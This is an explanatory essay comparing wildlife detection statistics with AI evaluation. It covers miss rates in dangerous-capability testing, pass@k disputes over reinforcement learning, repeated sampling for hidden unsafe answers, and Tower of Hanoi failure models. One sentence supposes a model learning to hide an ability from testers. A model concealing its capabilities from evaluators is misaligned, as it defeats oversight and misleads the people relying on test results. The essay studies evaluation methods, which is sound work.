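*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) found that if the analyst assumes nothing about how detection varies, the estimated share of missed animals converges to a lower bound. So with a lot of data, an analyst can show that trappers missed at least a certain number of animals. But a claim of absence requires an upper limit on that number, which has to come from an assumption.

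Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argued that correcting for missed detections isn't worth it because the correction can mislead as much as ignoring the problem. Detection depends on abundance, which is itself uncertain. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, replied that this holds only when detection varies extremely. They compare a species at 40% of sites that a visit finds about half the time with one at 80% of sites that a visit finds about a fifth of the time. After two visits to each site, surveyors would have seen either species at roughly 30% of sites. Given enough sites, an occupancy model can distinguish these cases and an uncorrected count can't, so going back to uncorrected counts would be a mistake even though the correction is imperfect.

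Royle advises improving the survey itself. In his calculations, going from five visits to 10 or 20 usually helped only a little, but the models' estimates were much closer together when each visit was more likely to detect the species. A surveyor worried about sites where the species is hard to detect should therefore spend money on better searches before paying for more visits.

### A model of tests that miss dangerous abilities

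Tests of AI systems can also miss capabilities that the systems have. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put all dangerous abilities on a single scale, y, and assume that each test can reveal one level of danger. Tests above the system's true level always fail, so there are no false alarms. Tests below it may succeed or miss, and the test sensitivity, r(y), describes how good the testing is at each level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds.

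If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y

This is the chance that all the tests between x and Y miss, so it corresponds to (1 − p)^K in a species survey. If the sensitivity is a constant k, this chance is e^(−k(Y − x)). The estimate is then below the true level by about 1/k on average, provided the true level is well above zero.

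Bova and colleagues simulated a system that becomes more dangerous by one unit per time step, to a maximum of 10, with an alarm threshold at 5. They compared good tests (k = 2) with tests a quarter as sensitive (k = 0.5). The better tests detected the crossing after half a time step on average. The weaker tests missed it completely just under 10% of the time, and when they did detect it, they took 1.5 time steps on average.

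The results were much worse when the tests were less sensitive at higher levels. If sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had funded harder tests, the chance of never noticing the crossing rose to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself was above level 6, both sets of tests missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. When all the good tests were above level 6 instead, they detected most crossings eventually, but about one time step later, and testers badly underestimated the danger until then.

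In another simulation, competition between companies reduced spending on new tests as systems improved. The estimates became more accurate at first, then suddenly much worse just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend starting early and splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers.

These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusions follow fairly directly from the assumptions. Bova and colleagues say that real test sensitivities are hard to infer and that their assumptions probably won't hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR, which report pass rates on families of tasks, but a pass rate doesn't show how often the test would miss a system that had the ability. Real tests can also raise false alarms, and their miss rate may change as systems improve.

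The model estimates a lower limit on what a system can do, and Bova and colleagues leave the upper limit to future work. If sensitivity is constant, the formula already gives a simple version. When the highest success is at level x, the 95% upper limit on the true level is x + 3/k, since e^(−3) is about 5%. The limit is 1.5 units above the highest success for k = 2, and 6 units above it for k = 0.5. But calculating it requires knowing k in the range where every test has failed, where testers have the least evidence about k.

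### What counts as a pond with toads?

Ecologists estimate p from sites where they have seen the species. AI testers would need something similar, and one candidate is a set of tasks that a model has solved at least once. In AISI's hacking puzzles, each of the 639 combinations of model and puzzle had ten attempts, like a pond visited ten times. The combinations with at least one success show how often success repeats.

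A second candidate, as with red teams, is a model that testers already know has the ability, such as one whose ability was discovered only later with better tools or a larger token budget. Rerunning the original test on several such models would measure how often the whole testing procedure misses the ability, which matters more than how often a single try fails.

The comparison with ponds is imperfect because a pond either has toads or doesn't, while an ability comes in degrees. An ability that is very hard to detect is close to an absent one on the same scale, so ψ depends on the threshold the tester sets for counting an ability as present.

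The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Testers find the abilities that are easiest to bring out, just as surveyors find the large populations, so the miss rate for known abilities probably understates the rate for unknown ones. The new model a developer wants to test is also usually more capable than any in the comparison set, which could make the test more or less sensitive. Bova and colleagues suggest that an ability may become easier to find once a model can use it in many settings, but harder again if the model learns to hide it.

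Repeat trials can also share an obstacle, such as a broken tool, just as a surveyor with poor hearing can miss the same calls on every visit. Trials that use different prompts, tools and testing teams are closer to independent visits, though teams that copy one another's methods will miss the same things.

AI testers have two advantages over ecologists. A model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) doesn't gain or lose abilities between trials, while toads can arrive or leave between visits. A thousand trials may also cost less than one trip to a wetland. But the strongest searches for an ability often involve training the model further, which changes the weights. Unlike listening longer at a pond, which doesn't add toads, extra training may give the model an ability it didn't have before.

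## Repeated sampling: does reinforcement learning add abilities or make rare ones common

Extra training can give a model a new ability, or it can make a rare ability common. To find out which, researchers take the model from before the training and sample it many times on problems that the trained model solves. If the old model sometimes solves them too, the ability was already there. Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about what this test shows for reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved language models' scores in mathematics and programming.

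### One success in k tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

To estimate it, a tester draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues used for programming tests in 2021, is

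pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%. That method underestimates the chance of success on average, because it allows the same failed answer to appear in a group more than once.

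The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, but it can still be imprecise. When k equals n, it is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers often draw only as many answers as the largest k they report, so the pass@k curve depends heavily on luck at the largest values of k, which most of the dispute is about.

### Weak models with thousands of tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several fairly weak models and found that a single try can miss much of what a model can solve. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of maths problems.

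None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 tries at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. By the rule of three, 10,000 failures put the success rate on any one problem below 0.03%.

Rare successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of tries per maths problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they picked one final answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the largest improvement in the share of correct final answers was from 40.5% to 41.4%. An attacker who can check each answer by running it can still pick out the rare successes.

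### Base models overtake trained ones

The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The most common method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. If every answer fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a good reason to expect the training to amplify abilities the model already has.

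Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on six maths benchmarks. They compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions got the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem from each model. They also ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with pictures.

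The trained models were clearly better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%, but the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 9 onwards. With 100 tries per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model will solve only six.

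Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training. The next table gives its scores on 821 held-out competition problems (Omni-MATH) and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
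| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

They concluded that the training makes models sample good answers more efficiently but adds no new reasoning, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model scored well above its base model at every k.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. By step 450 the model had lost about 43 of the 821 harder problems, but only four on MATH500. Yue and colleagues also trained the same base model with six different algorithms. At k = 256, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the held-out problems and three scored slightly lower. Large gains at k = 1 with almost none at k = 256 look like sharpening, whether or not the model also loses anything.

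The lists of solved problems are harder to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If each of the four differences were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the base model missed. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 tries on average will fail all 1,024 tries in 37% of tests, so a second run would probably have produced different lists.

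Two later papers that support the sharpening view have similar weaknesses. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the benchmark had 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

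### Longer training, and problems that nobody had seen the model solve

Perhaps the training was too short. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Its average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. However, they reported average scores and not pass@k at large k, so the starting model might have caught up if given more tries. Part of the gain also came from learning the answer format, because the starting model had failed some easy puzzles only by putting its answers in a box instead of between the tags the instructions asked for.

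In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), whether the trained model beat the base model at k = 256 depended on the benchmark and the training method. Ordinary GRPO scored higher than the base model on the 2024 AIME (73.3% to 66.7%), matched it on the 2025 AIME, and scored lower on another benchmark (90.6% to 100%). A modified version of GRPO beat the base model on the 2025 AIME (66.7% to 46.7%).

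More direct evidence comes from tasks on which the starting model never succeeded. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The factories are written in a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen solutions in it. One family of puzzles includes tasks such as accepting only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. The model Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in this family within 128 tries.

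Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no improvement, as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The failure of ordinary training is also evidence of how rare successes were. Each training step used 768 attempts, so 100 steps without a success would put the average success rate below about 0.004% if the attempts were independent, a much lower limit than 128 tries on one puzzle can give. A rise from that level to nearly 100% is hard to describe as merely bringing out an existing ability, although the model must already have been able to write programs that passed some of the tests.

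The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model's success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. Practising on related puzzles about matching patterns could replace the partial credit, but practising on equally difficult ones about reading the colours as numbers didn't help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found something similar with a graph-search task. Several supposedly better training methods failed when the model never produced a correct answer, but adding easier examples to the training data eventually let it learn the original task.

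In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used pass@k to choose what to teach. They gave five models 256 tries at each problem in a training set, showed them a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

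Across the five models, the base versions left 538 benchmark problems unsolved, and the trained versions solved 226 of these. The base models would have solved some of those 226 with a second set of 256 tries. But chance would also make the trained models fail some problems that the base models had solved, and they failed only 38 of these, so most of the gain must be real. The cause is less clear, because a stronger teacher wrote the worked solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a teacher's solutions extends what a model can do.

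Three other recent papers report gains from reinforcement learning. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write formal specifications for programs solved more problems in eight tries than its starting point, a version trained only on examples, solved in 256. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), models that could use tools solved a few more questions in the category where the paper predicted the largest effect, but showed no gain on MATH500. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method called MaxRL and reports three problems from the 2025 AIME that only the model trained with it could solve.

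| Study | Tries per problem | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | 95% upper limit on success rate if all tries fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 0 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, five models | 256 | 226 | 38 | 1.2% |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 33 | 1 | 1.2% |
| *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* | 64 | 5 | 1 | 4.6% |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | 4,096 | 3 | 0 | 0.07% |

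Chance could easily explain a split of five to one, but not 33 to one. The last column shows how rare an ability each study could have missed in the untrained model. Some comparisons could have missed even more common abilities. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best result from two tries was better than its base model's best from 16, but a model that fails 16 times could still have a success rate of up to 17%.

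### A cut-off for "impossible"

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* shows how much the answer depends on the threshold for calling a problem infeasible. The paper counts a problem as infeasible for a model if all 128 tries fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, which the paper uses as its cut-off. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 128 tries in 28% of tests.

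The paper's experiment used calculations in four invented systems, one modelled on the rotors of an Enigma machine. Training covered only single operations, and the test problems required two to five operations in a row. The paper counts a problem as feasible if the model's success rate on it is at least 12.5%. Of the problems that were infeasible before training, 22.6% became feasible, and the model's average success rate on these was about 60%.

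The paper's explanation is that success rates compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will complete five steps with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it will complete them 17% of the time. The paper regards this as a new capability, but a model with a 0.24% success rate can already solve the problem occasionally. It has a 73% chance of failing 128 tries in a row, and it would need about 1,230 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the paper's explanation is right, the model could probably already solve many of the "infeasible" problems, but too rarely for 128 tries to show it.

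Other papers define a missing ability differently. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sort a model's wrong answers by whether the problem was beyond the model or the model made a slip. They restart the model from various points in its reasoning, at most 16 times from each, and call the problem a "capability gap" if the success rate is 10% or lower from every point, including the beginning. A problem that the model solves in 6% of its tries can count as a capability gap, even though the model would have a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries.

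Much of the dispute is therefore about wording, since both sides could accept that a success rate rose from 0.24% to 17% and still disagree about whether to call the ability new. For someone assessing a dangerous ability, the success rate before training matters less than how much training it takes to raise it. A hundred steps of practice on single operations was enough here, so 128 failures on the full task were weak evidence of what the model could do after a little more training.

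### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Large values of k also create the opposite error of crediting a model with an ability it doesn't have. Under the scoring rules in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), a valid AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%. It would therefore solve about 19 of 30 problems, the same number as the trained model in Yue and colleagues' test.

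The count alone isn't enough to tell whether the model can do the maths or was guessing. Language models don't spread their wrong answers evenly over a thousand numbers, so they may do better or worse than a random guesser on any given problem.

Yue and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they had the base model answer the AIME problems without any reasoning and removed the 12 that it occasionally got right. The base model still scored higher than the trained model at large k on the remaining 18. Second, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven of these. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one correct chain of reasoning. For the trained model, the count was four out of six. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the rare successes included correct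 reasoning in 24 of 25 cases for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one.

Checking by hand whether a model reasoned correctly can be hard. The paper prints two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all of four things. The model sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is correct. One could reasonably say that the model was able to solve the problem, or that it got lucky.

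The MaxRL result is the most vulnerable to this objection. It rests on three problems with 4,096 tries each, and random guessing would produce about 12 correct answers in that many tries. The two comparison models got none, so they clearly weren't guessing evenly, but a model that gives more varied answers will also get more right by accident. The paper notes that the other models assigned MaxRL's answers very low probability. That could mean the reasoning was new or just that it was odd, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

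Programs are much harder to get right by accident because they have to pass a whole set of tests, so the Manufactoria results are better evidence of a new ability than any of the AIME results.

### Where to spend the next samples

Sampling every problem thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know which unsolved problems to prioritize for more attempts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested a way to set such priorities when looking for unsafe answers. The same approach could be used to rank unsolved tasks by their similarity to solved ones.

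In one test, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each. In a separate run, it answered each prompt 150 times. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the short run, 790 (16%) had at least one in the long run.

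To predict which ones, they trained a classifier on the results of the short run, using the wording and meaning of each prompt. They then ranked the 4,923 prompts by predicted risk. In the riskiest tenth, 41% had an unsafe answer during the long run, about 2.5 times the average. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 1.9 times. For Qwen, a simpler method, ranking prompts by how closely they resembled the ones that had already failed, did almost as well, at 2.4 times the average.

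Some of these hidden failures may be scoring errors. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human reader on only 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge wrongly flagged even one safe answer in a thousand, 14% of prompts with 150 safe answers would have at least one flagged.

The ranking is also much better for finding failures than for showing that there are none. Sampling only the riskiest tenth of prompts would have found 201 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures with a tenth of the sampling. The other 589 would still be among the 4,430 prompts that were not sampled again, so 13% of that group would be failing prompts, only slightly less than the 16% at the start.

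## Tower of Hanoi: sudden collapse, accumulated error or giving up

Success rates also fall when a task gets longer, even if each step is as easy as before. In June 2025 this became the subject of a public argument about a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player must move all the others off it, then move them back on top afterwards, so each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

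### The Apple experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and getting pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. They drew 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with a budget of 64,000 tokens per answer for most models. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer a failure.

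Every reasoning model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to about zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed they started to write less, even though most of their budget was unused.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't have a general ability to reason through such problems. Their case is strong because the obvious alternative explanations seem to fail. The models weren't running out of space, since their first mistake in a ten-disk puzzle typically came around move 100 of 1,023. They also didn't seem to lack a method, since putting the algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Length alone couldn't explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves,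 but failed a river crossing that takes only 11, usually by about the fourth move.

### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Apple's clearest mistake was in the river-crossing puzzles. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat. Apple had tested these unsolvable puzzles and scored every answer as a failure, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero. Apple dropped them from the revised paper and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs.

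Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave only solvable crossings to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials of each. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, for which the puzzle is solvable only up to three pairs, or with four-person boats and as many as 100 pairs. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. So the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, and not all reasoning models fail at three pairs.

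Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk one takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. Lawsen says models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

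In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always got it right. This shows that they can produce the algorithm, perhaps from memory, since the program is a standard textbook exercise, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves.

Two follow-ups shortened the output instead. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still failed from about eight disks up. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave two models a tool that made one move, blocked it if it was illegal and showed the new position. These models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they kept cycling through the same positions. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so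 the exact number of disks at which failures began is unreliable.

These results make output length an unlikely cause of the failures at eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also attribute the failures to the structure of the larger puzzles, but that doesn't follow, because a model that supplies a few moves at a time still has to get all 255 right.

### Three models of the same curve

In the threshold model, the ability simply ends at some number of disks. In the give-up model, familiar from the dot experiments, the system stops trying. In the accumulated-error model, each move is correct with probability q, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the solution:

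P(success with N disks) = q^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success if q = 99% | Success if q = 99.9% | Chance of no success in 25 tries if q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 66% |

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A rate of 90% falls to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% over the next five disks. This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, even though the individual moves are no harder.

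A score of zero in 25 tries is also consistent with success rates of up to 11%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and none of its nine-disk puzzles. (No score out of 25 equals 18.2%, so Apple's filter for badly formatted answers probably removed a few.) The accumulated-error model predicts a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, the chance of failing all 25 tries is more than 40%.

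The accuracy curve therefore can't settle which model is right. Other measurements can help.

| Evidence | The ability ends at some size | Errors accumulate | The system gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per move | Drops at that size | About the same at every size | High until it stops trying |
| First error | Early in any puzzle that is too large | After a similar number of moves at every size | Where the solution breaks off or becomes careless |
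| Length of reasoning | No clear prediction | Grows with the puzzle | Shrinks, with budget to spare |
| One move per request, with checking | Still fails | Succeeds | Probably succeeds, since each request is small |

### Where the first error comes

If q is 99%, the first error comes at move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. Apple's finding that ten-disk solutions went wrong around move 100 is therefore good evidence against an output limit but not against accumulated error. Its finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks fits accumulated error less well, because it suggests that q falls as the puzzle grows. But an average over 25 runs would have a standard error of about 20 moves, so a gap of 50 moves between two such averages isn't decisive.

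Apple made two further arguments against accumulated error, and neither is very strong. The first was that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token. But repeated runs at that setting are nearly identical, so 25 of them provide about as much evidence as one trial. A model with an 18.2% success rate at eight disks would fail a single trial 82% of the time.

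The second was that models didn't improve when the prompt contained the algorithm. A model that already knows the algorithm but makes mistakes carrying it out wouldn't improve either. Apple anticipated this and repeated the test with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less well known. But the algorithm in that prompt was a search that tries every move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

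Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many of the opening moves the model had to write. The prompt contained a simple rule for choosing each move, and they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves rose, for all three models they tested. Neither a limit on the number of disks nor a failure to find the solution can explain this, because the number of disks never changed and the prompt contained the rule for solving the puzzle.

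They also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. In their explanation, the mechanism by which a model selects relevant earlier text is slightly inaccurate. These small inaccuracies add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. With two directions it simplifies to

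accuracy = 1 − e^(−(L/c)²)

where c is the number of moves and L is larger for a less noisy model. The next table sets both models to 50% at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulated noise, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The noise model gives a steeper collapse than a constant error rate does, but also a longer tail. At 1,000 moves, a tester would need about 430 trials under the noise model for a 95% chance of seeing a success, compared with about 3,070 under a constant error rate. So a sharp drop is poor evidence that success has become impossible.

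Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of them well. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since other causes could produce a similar curve.

Length alone does not easily explain the river-crossing results. A 10% success rate over 11 moves would mean a per-move accuracy of about 81%, far below what the same models achieved on the Tower of Hanoi. Accumulated error can explain this only if q differs between puzzles. That is reasonable, because choosing a safe boatload takes some search, but it means that some of the failures came from not finding the right move, not just from mistakes in carrying out a long list of moves.

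### Did the models give up?

The best evidence for giving up is that the models wrote less reasoning on puzzles beyond their limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too large for it.

A model can shorten its reasoning and still answer. Readers of Lawsen's first draft said that models facing a large puzzle often skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves. A model that does this probably has a lower q, so giving up on the careful method could make errors accumulate faster. Giving up and accumulated error are then hard to separate as explanations.

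More effort didn't help, at least for Gemini. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle, the copies kept writing at length on puzzles they couldn't solve. They did worse than a single model, struggling with four or more disks, and mostly moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

Transcripts would be the most direct evidence, as they were for AISI's hacking puzzles. They would show whether an answer broke off after 60 correct moves with an apology about length, or listed 255 moves and got the 61st wrong. Apple's simulator recorded the first wrong move, but the paper doesn't count the answers that stopped voluntarily, and the format filter may have removed some of them.

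### Long runs without an error

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models can keep going when there is nothing to work out. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, named some of the words, and asked for a running total. If every step succeeds with probability q, the longest task the model completes with probability s has

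steps = ln(s)/ln(q)

With a 50% success rate, a model can complete 69 steps at q = 99% and 693 at q = 99.9%. That improvement would raise its score on a test of short questions by less than one percentage point, but would add a little over three disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzles it can solve at that success rate.

In practice q wasn't constant. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, later answers got worse, even in very large models. This didn't happen to the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before each answer.

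They also measured the largest number of additions each model could do in a single answer at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. All four models would get nearly every short sum right, so a short test would hardly distinguish them.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a separate request for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability q and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

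1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

At q = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in 970,000 moves, so about a third of million-move runs would be perfect. With a lead of four votes, 99% of them would be perfect.

Fairly small models without reasoning were enough for this, which is strong evidence against a threshold in the ability to make the moves themselves. But the researchers had divided up the task, and their software kept track of the position. The collapse Apple reported is real for a model working alone in one answer, which is the case its claim was about.

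### When every vote is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the error rate at each step of two of Apple's puzzles, again with the strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. On the checkers puzzle, it was nearly always right at most steps, but with 12 or more checkers on each side it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps.

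At the hardest steps, the model tended to lose count when copying a long row of identical checkers, represented as letters, and write a row of the wrong length. It usually made the same mistake each time, so voting did not correct it. With one request per move and voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side but only 16% with 12. A tester could easily mistake this copying problem for the limit of the model's ability to solve the puzzle.

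Pushkin and Abbé got past these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead and comparing predictions that started from different positions. The success rate rose to 56% with 12 checkers and was 76% with 13. Different models also had trouble with different steps. Changing the question revealed all of this, which repeating the same question could not have done.

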